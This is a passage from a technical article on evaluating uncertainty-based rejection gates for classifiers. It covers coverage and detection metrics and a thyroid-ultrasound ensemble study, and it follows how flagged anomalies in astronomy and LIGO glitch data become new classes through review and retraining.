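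The vertical axis can show a different kind of loss, such as a penalty for inaccurate probabilities. Hofman and colleagues found that the best uncertainty score for rejecting inputs depends on which loss the curve shows.

The area under the curve (AURC) is the average error rate across all levels of coverage, so lower is better. It includes levels that nobody would use, and it gives great weight to confident mistakes. Suppose a classifier makes one mistake on 1,000 inputs. If the mistake is its 500th most certain answer, it affects the error rate only at coverages of 50% or more. If it is the most certain answer, it affects every level, the error rate at the lowest coverage is 100%, and the area is about 11 times as large.

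*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes plotting the share of *all* inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong. In the example, this falls from 19% to 6.5%. Moving the single mistake to the top now only doubles the area, which the paper calls AUGRC. The area has a simple formula, where *a* is the forced-choice accuracy and *A* is the AUROC for separating would-be mistakes from correct answers:

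$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - A)\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

In the formula, the area depends on both the classifier and the gate. A classifier with 90% accuracy and a gate that flags inputs at random scores 0.050, while one with 81% accuracy and a fairly good gate, with an AUROC of 0.8, scores 0.049. Someone choosing a complete system may want both effects in one number, but a claim about the gate requires comparing systems that use the same classifier.

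### Measures of detection

AUROC for detecting anomalies depends only on how new inputs rank against known ones, not on whether the classifier labels the known inputs correctly. A gate therefore scores lower for giving high uncertainty to the 45 cats and dogs that the classifier would have mislabelled. AUROC also averages over thresholds that would flag most of the known inputs.

The false-flag rate at 95% detection depends heavily on the few anomalies that are hardest to catch. Suppose 94 of the 100 new inputs score higher than every cat and dog, but the other six are aeroplanes that all the members confidently label as dogs. To catch 95, the gate must catch at least one of those aeroplanes, which requires a threshold so low that it also flags nearly every cat and dog, giving a false-flag rate close to 100%.

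Some papers count known inputs as "positive", so their false-positive rate is instead the share of anomalies the gate misses when it accepts 95% of known inputs. By that measure, the same gate's rate is only 6%. Its AUROC is about 0.94.

The open-set classification rate curve plots, for each threshold, the share of known inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly against the share of new inputs that it accepts. Forced choice is the point on this curve where the system labels 90% of known inputs correctly and accepts all new ones. At the gate's point, those shares are 85% and 20%. The curve can never rise above the forced-choice accuracy, so a good detector can't make up for a poor classifier.

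Since both axes are shares within a group, the curve doesn't change with the number of new inputs. But it doesn't show how many of the remaining 15% of known inputs received a flag and how many a wrong label. In the example, 90 received a flag and 45 a wrong label. If the gate had withheld only the 45 correct labels and left all 90 mistakes in place, the point on the curve would be the same.

### Scoring detection and misclassification together

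A benchmark by Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, counts both accepted anomalies and wrong labels as failures. The system may use two uncertainty scores, one for detecting anomalies and one for predicting mistakes, and accepts an input only if it passes both thresholds. Precision is then the share of accepted inputs that are known and correctly labelled, and recall is the share of all known inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly. For the example, the F1 is

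$$\frac{2 \times 765}{830 + 900} \approx 0.88$$

with the gate and 0.85 for forced choice. With no new inputs, forced choice would be slightly ahead, by 0.900 to 0.895.

A combined score can change which classifier looks best. Li, Sha and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-100 in the usual way and another with CutMix, which pastes parts of training images into one another. The CutMix network was slightly more accurate and better at detecting images of handwritten digits, but its confidence was less useful for identifying its own mistakes. The ordinary network did better on the combined measures.

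The benchmark also suggests that a better classifier can help more than a better detector. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the maximum probability alone gave an F1 of 67.4 out of 100 when the unfamiliar images resembled the known ones and 57.0 when they didn't. Adding the best of the other scores raised these to 67.7 and 59.2. Using maximum probability alone but training the classifier with SURE+ raised them to 70.7 and 61.4. SURE+ trains on heavily altered images and averages the network's weights over time, and it increased accuracy on the known classes from 77% to 82%.

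Adding a second score can never lower the benchmark's F1, because F1 is calculated using the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data, and the options always include a threshold for the second score that accepts everything. Small gains are therefore weak evidence that a second score would help in practice.

### How comparisons become unfair

Comparing error rates without coverage makes a gate look better than it is. In the example, the gated classifier has an error rate of 7.8%, versus 19% for the one that always answers, but it leaves 170 inputs for someone else to handle. A fair comparison reports coverage, penalizes each flag, and includes random flagging as a baseline. Flagging 170 inputs at random would prevent about 32 errors, compared with 125 for the gate.

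A high detection rate can mislead on its own because it may come from flagging almost everything, and the results for the chemical-plant system don't rule this out. But treating every flag on a known input as a mistake can make a gate look worse than it is. Narasimhan and colleagues point out that standard OOD detectors tend to reject known inputs that the classifier would mislabel. In the example, flag precision is only 47%, but 73.5% of flags prevent an error.

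Choosing thresholds on the test anomalies gives a gate information it wouldn't have in real use. Li, Sha and colleagues measured the effect with CIFAR-100 as the known data and handwritten digits as the test anomalies. They chose thresholds once with CIFAR-10 photographs as stand-in anomalies and once with the test data. One of their scores, ReAct, limits unusually strong signals inside the network before measuring its confidence. The table gives F1 out of 100.

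| Score | Thresholds chosen on stand-ins | Thresholds chosen on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Using both scores beat using ReAct alone by 1.1 points when thresholds were chosen on the stand-ins. Choosing thresholds on the test data instead added 5.9 points to the combined system. If only ReAct's threshold came from the test data, ReAct alone would appear to beat the combination by 4.3 points. These results come from one network and one pair of anomaly sources, but they show that tuning can affect the results more than the choice of method.

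It is also unfair to compare a gated ensemble with a single ungated network, because any improvement from averaging the ensemble's members would be attributed to the gate. The forced-choice labels should come from the same ensemble.

### Thyroid scans from a different source

A study of thyroid ultrasound shows how the comparison changes with the data. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) trained ensembles of five networks to classify thyroid lumps as benign or malignant. The system sends an image to a radiologist if the ensemble's mutual information, a measure of disagreement among the networks, is too high or if the probability of cancer is in the middle range. Otherwise, it recommends a biopsy when that probability is high and suggests no biopsy when it is low.

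In tests on 5,000 images from the development collection, the classifier that always answered made 559 errors, or 11%. The gated system answered 3,443 cases and made 162 errors, or 4.7%. Of these, 148 were biopsy recommendations for benign lumps and 14 were malignant lumps for which it suggested no biopsy. The radiologist would have received the other 1,557 images, including 397 that the first classifier got wrong. If all errors are equally bad, the gated system is better only if a review is less than about a quarter as bad as an error.

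Mutual information was the worst of three scores at ranking mistakes, as it was in Hofman and colleagues' test on forest types. Its average AUGRC was 0.030, compared with 0.026 for variance and 0.023 for maximum probability. The formula above converts these values to AUROCs of about 0.76, 0.80 and 0.83.

The ensemble itself added little over its individual members. With maximum probability as the score, it sent 32.3% of images for review, while the members sent an average of 33.3%. Its suggestions of no biopsy were right 98.9% of the time, compared with 97.9% for the members.

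Sadib and colleagues then trained a final ensemble on the development collection, fixed its thresholds, and tested it on 614 images from another source. These images also showed only benign and malignant lumps, so they tested the ensemble on unfamiliar data but not on new classes. When it had to answer every case, the ensemble made 204 errors (33%). At the planned threshold, half of the development images had passed the disagreement check, but only 21% of the new images did. After the probability check, the system answered 100 cases, got 22 wrong, and sent the other 514 (84%) to a radiologist.

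The table shows the planned setting and four others, which Sadib and colleagues also fixed in advance. Each setting is named for the share of development images it was meant to let past the disagreement check. The last column is the share of reviewed images that forced choice would have got wrong. If all errors cost the same, this share is also the most a review can cost, as a fraction of the cost of an error, and still be worthwhile.

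| Setting | Cases answered | Errors among answers | Would-be errors among reviewed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (planned) | 100 (16%) | 22 (22%) | 35% |
| 70% | 184 (30%) | 62 (34%) | 33% |
| 80% | 227 (37%) | 83 (37%) | 31% |
| 90% | 158 (26%) | 35 (22%) | 37% |
| 95% | 160 (26%) | 35 (22%) | 37% |

The results don't follow a simple trend because each setting also has its own probability thresholds. At the 70% and 80% settings, the system did no better than sending the same number of images to a radiologist at random. Even at the planned setting, forced choice would have mislabeled 35% of the images sent for review, barely more than the 33% for the whole collection. The extra disagreement made the system more cautious on unfamiliar data, but it did not reliably predict which images the ensemble would get wrong.

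The members' probabilities were also much less reliable on the new images. The average gap between the predicted probability of cancer and its actual frequency rose from about 1 percentage point to 19. Several differences between the collections could explain this. The development collection had a higher share of malignant lumps (71%, compared with 38% in the new one), and the researchers cropped the two sets of images using different kinds of annotation.

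The best argument for the gate depends on weighting errors by their severity. Forced choice labelled 42 malignant lumps benign, while the gated system never advised against a biopsy for a malignant lump. All 22 of its errors at the planned setting were unnecessary biopsy recommendations. If an unnecessary biopsy counts as 1 and a missed cancer as 10, the errors total 42 × 10 + 162 = 582 for forced choice and 22 for the gated system. The gated system would still have the lower total if each review counted as slightly more than an unnecessary biopsy.

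However, that comparison is unfair to forced choice, which used a cut-off of 50% despite the high cost assigned to missing a cancer. Recommending a biopsy for every lump would have missed no cancers and produced 378 unnecessary recommendations, for a total cost of 378 instead of 582. The gated system has a lower total cost than that rule only if a review costs less than 356/514, or about 0.69, of an unnecessary biopsy. A forced-choice classifier with a well-chosen cut-off might lower this limit further.

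## What happens to flagged inputs

"Anomaly" starts as a placeholder label. An uncertainty gate on a cat-or-dog classifier may give it to aeroplanes, foxes, blurred dogs and photographs from a broken camera. Before any of these can become a class, someone has to sort the flagged inputs, name the groups, retrain the classifier and check that it still recognises cats and dogs.

### What a flagged set contains

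Faulty data can outnumber discoveries. *Anomaly detection in the Zwicky Transient Facility DR3* (Malanchev and Pruzhinskaya, 2020) applied four outlier-detection algorithms to more than 2.25 million objects from a survey of the night sky. An expert examined the 277 outliers they found. Of these, 188 (68%) were bogus, with causes such as image-processing errors or an asteroid overlapping a star. Astronomers had already reported another 66, and only 23 (8%) were missing from the catalogues.

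*Dataset of artefacts for machine learning applications in astronomy* (2025) labels the survey's common recording faults as their own classes, so a classifier can learn to recognise them instead of sending them to an expert again. Flagged inputs can also reveal doubtful labels. In *Supervised detection of anomalous light-curves in massive astronomical catalogs* (2014), 45 of the outliers had a known type in other catalogues, but their changes in brightness didn't fit that type.

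### Grouping flags and choosing what to review

Grouping similar flags lets a reviewer judge a few groups instead of hundreds of separate inputs. Gaudreault (2026), in *Detecting Novel Concepts in Data Streams*, describes several algorithms that hold flagged inputs in a buffer until enough similar ones accumulate. One of them, ECSMiner, calculates two averages for each buffered input: its distance to its nearest neighbours in the buffer, $D_{buffer}$, and its distance to its nearest neighbours in the closest known class, $D_{known}$. It combines them as

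$$\frac{D_{known} - D_{buffer}}{\max(D_{known},\, D_{buffer})}$$

If an aeroplane is at an average distance of 2 from other flagged aeroplanes and 8 from the nearest dogs, it scores (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. A blurred dog that is closer to ordinary dogs than to anything in the buffer gets a negative score. ECSMiner declares a new class when enough buffered inputs have positive scores.

A compact group can come from drift in a known class as well as from a new class. Another algorithm, MINAS, treats a group as drift if it lies close to a known class and as a new class if it lies further away, so it could treat a group of foxes as part of "dog". Gaudreault adds that algorithms often split one new class into several groups, which a reviewer would have to merge.

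Reviewers can also use their first findings to decide what to inspect next. In *Photometric classification and out-of-taxonomy detection of ZTF transients with FLARE*, Sasli, Fontinele Nunes and colleagues (2026) simulated this with 1,628 objects in the sky that had suddenly brightened, 53 of them from outside the known classes. After every 20 inspections, the system re-ranked the remaining objects using the reviewer's labels. The table shows the share of the 53 that the reviewer found.

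| Objects inspected | Fixed ranking | Updated ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21% | 30% |
| 100 | 34% | 60% |
| 250 | 66% | 83% |

The simulated reviewer never made a mistake, and unknown objects were much more common than in the real stream. Most of the 53 were novae (explosions on the surface of dead stars), so the system had plenty of examples of them to learn from. It found the rarer types more slowly.

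### How a pile of "None of the Above" became a class

Gravity Spy, a project that sorts noise from the LIGO gravitational-wave observatories, is a real example of the whole process. It uses a neural network and volunteers to classify glitches, which are short bursts of noise that interfere with the observatories' measurements. The network's 22 classes included "None of the Above", which was a trained anomaly class rather than an uncertainty gate.

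In the 2019–2020 observing run, about 12% of the confidently classified glitches at the Livingston site received that label. *Discovering features in gravitational-wave data* (Soni, Berry and colleagues, 2021) describes how experts noticed that these glitches were most common on days when the ground shook more. Many resembled a group of unusually short glitches that the network had labelled "Scattered Light", a known class. The experts concluded that both belonged to a new class, which they named Fast Scattering.

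The 400 training examples of the new class, Fast Scattering, came from glitches that the old network had labelled Scattered Light with more than 90% confidence. A gate based on the network's top probability would probably have accepted them all. The retrained network labelled about 55,000 Livingston glitches as Fast Scattering, more than twice the roughly 24,000 in the old "None of the Above" pile. Reviewing only that pile would have revealed the class but missed many of its members.

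Soni and colleagues also tried to protect the old classes. Their second new class resembled a known one called Tomte, so they added 300 more Tomte examples to the training data. After retraining, they reclassified a fifth of the run's data and tracked which labels changed. At Livingston, 42% of the labels changed, mostly to the new classes. At the other site, some glitches moved from one old class to another, and a visual check confirmed that the new labels were right.

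Volunteers independently identified nearly the same class as the experts' Fast Scattering and called it Crown. A network trained on the experts' examples labelled more than 99% of Crown glitches as Fast Scattering, while one trained on the volunteers' examples labelled about 85% of Fast Scattering glitches as Crown. To propose a class, volunteers had to show that it was distinct and common enough to matter. One proposed class, Falcon, occurred only during a two-hour problem with a detector, which may not justify a permanent label.

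### Averaging predictions over time

The 2023 follow-up by Arévalo and colleagues automates the path from flag to class for the simulated chemical plant. Their system first smooths the ensemble's predictions by averaging each one with those before it:

$$\hat y^{\,w}_i = \frac{1}{N_w + 1}\sum_{k=i-N_w}^{i} \hat y_k$$

Here $\hat y_k$ is the prediction for sample *k* and $N_w$ is the window size. Taken literally, the formula averages class numbers, so an even mix of normal operation (0) and fault 12 would become fault 6. A majority vote would avoid this problem.

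Smoothing raised the ensemble H5-2's average F1 on anomalies from 0.63 without a window to 0.81 with a window of 20 and 0.88 with a window of 50. A single mistaken prediction matters less when its neighbours are correct, but smoothing can also remove correct flags if they are in the minority. This may explain why another ensemble's F1 on fault 8 fell from 0.44 to 0.25 with a window of 50.

Smoothing delays flags. Samples are three minutes apart, so if the output changes once half the window has changed, a window of 20 samples delays a flag by about 30 minutes and a window of 50 by about 75. The delay matters little in the test, where each fault lasts 40 hours, but the larger window could miss a fault that lasted only half an hour. Smoothing raised H5-2's already surprising F1 on fault 3 to 0.93, but it would also strengthen any quirk of the single test recording.

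### Retraining on flags that nobody has checked

To retrain, the system collects consecutive flagged samples until it has enough, gives them all one new label and adds them to the old training data. It then retrains every member of the ensemble and replaces the old ensemble with the retrained one. Arévalo and colleagues tested this with M3 and two other ensembles without neural networks, introducing one fault at a time. Collecting 250 samples takes at least 12.5 hours of plant operation.

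The retrained M3 had an average F1 of 0.39 over all 21 faults, including the four it had already been trained on, where it scored at least 0.95. Over the 17 new faults, it averaged only about 0.25, and the other two ensembles averaged about 0.29. In the earlier study, M3's F1 for flagging anomalies was 0.40, so it seems to have been worse at recognising a fault after training on it than at flagging one beforehand.

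Wrongly flagged samples are a likely cause. If the cat-or-dog gate flags 60 aeroplanes and 40 blurred dogs, and the system labels all 100 "new class", the retrained classifier learns to group blurred dogs with aeroplanes. A reviewer could have corrected a flag on a blurred dog before retraining, but the retrained classifier may confidently mislabel the next one without flagging it. Arévalo and colleagues acknowledge that the samples they collected may include other faults.

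Retraining can also worsen performance on the old classes. The table shows M3's F1 after it collected different numbers of samples, with fault 7 as the new fault.

| Samples collected | Normal operation | Fault 6 | Fault 12 | New class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 250 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 350 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.43 |

More data made the result worse, as one would expect if the extra samples were mostly false flags. With fault 15, however, collecting 350 samples instead of 150 raised the F1 on normal operation from 0.35 to 0.76 but lowered the F1 on the new class from 0.26 to zero. The individual figures are unreliable, since another experiment with the same settings as the middle row gave the new class an F1 of 0.72 instead of 0.42.

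An engineer can catch this damage by testing the retrained ensemble on held-out examples of every old class before deploying it. The gate also needs a new threshold because retraining changes the uncertainty scores.

### How best to use a few confirmed examples

In the two cases that Sasli and colleagues tested with FLARE, confirmed examples were more useful for training the classifier than for adjusting the anomaly detector. They used 11 confirmed members of a new class in three ways. The table shows the share of the class's other members that each method detected at a false-flag rate of about 1%.

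| Use of the 11 examples | Stars torn apart by black holes | Novae |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight the anomaly scores | 57% | 35% |
| Train a simple classifier on the existing features | 68% | about 82% |
| Retrain the main classifier with a new class | 85% | about 83% |

Reweighting the scores to find one new class also made the detector worse at finding others. After the researchers tuned the scores on the 11 torn-apart stars, detection of other unknown types fell from 19% to 7%.

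Reaching 80% detection took about six examples of torn-apart stars but about 16 of novae, which resemble several known classes. The researchers drew these examples without regard to their anomaly scores, whereas in practice a reviewer usually sees the highest-scoring inputs first.

### Finding a class and learning its extent

The examples that reveal a new class may be poor examples for training a classifier to recognise it. Sasli and Coughlin (2026), in *Anomaly-ranked confirmation slows new-class learning*, tested this on five datasets: LIGO glitches, heart recordings, objects that brighten in the sky, CIFAR-100 and photographs of food. They left one class out of training and scored its members with a detector whose score is high when the classifier's raw scores for all the known classes are low. They then added a few confirmed members as a new class, retrained the classifier and measured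 the share of the new class's held-out members it recognised at a false-flag rate of 1%.

In all five datasets, the classifier learned to recognise the members of a class that the detector had flagged before it learned to recognise the others. With one randomly chosen glitch as the only training example, it recognised 69% of the flagged members of that class but 24% of the unflagged ones. The gap closed only after about 40 examples. For CIFAR-100, it recognised 86% of flagged members after one example, but only 79% of unflagged members after 40.

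Sasli and Coughlin then compared ways of choosing the examples on three of the datasets. One used the members with the highest anomaly scores, and another used random members. A third, the hand-off, started with the two highest-scoring members, retrained the classifier, and then chose at random from the members the new classifier recognised, retraining further along the way. The table shows recognition after ten examples.

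| Dataset | Random | Highest-scoring | Hand-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIGO glitches (8 classes) | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-100 (13 classes) | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Heart recordings (11 classes) | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

On all three datasets, the classifier learned less from the highest-scoring members than from random ones. Across all 22 glitch classes, recognition after ten examples was 0.17 lower on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.24). Matching ten random glitches took about 18 high-scoring ones. On CIFAR-100, the classifier learned less from 20 high-scoring images than from five random ones.

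If the new class is "aeroplane", the gate might give its highest scores to biplanes. Ten biplanes are enough to show that the class exists, but a classifier trained on them may learn to recognise only biplanes and continue to label airliners as dogs. A random sample of aeroplanes would cover more of the class. Choosing the lowest-scoring members did no better than random choice overall.

A reviewer can't pick random members of a class before knowing which inputs belong to it, so Sasli and Coughlin ran a more realistic test on glitches and CIFAR-100, in which some of the reviewer's labels went to known classes and a second new class. With 20 labels, reviewing the highest-scoring glitches found an average of 15.6 members of the target class, compared with 12.9 for a random sample of all flagged glitches. But the random sample led to better recognition (0.66) than the highest-scoring glitches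 (0.57), and the hand-off did best (0.68). On CIFAR-100, the random sample beat the highest-scoring images by only 0.02, and the hand-off beat them by 0.07.

The detector was not an ensemble, so the size of the effect may differ for a gate based on disagreement among ensemble members. The missing classes came from existing datasets, and a new class may behave differently. Results for individual glitch classes varied considerably between training runs, although the average penalty was more stable.

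The known classes also affect how many examples a classifier needs to learn a new one. In Sasli and Coughlin's tests, the classifier typically needed about 4.3 examples to recognise 80% of a missing glitch class's members when the known classes were the closest to it, and 1.6 when they were the most distant. A cat-or-dog classifier should therefore need more examples to learn "fox" than to learn "aeroplane".
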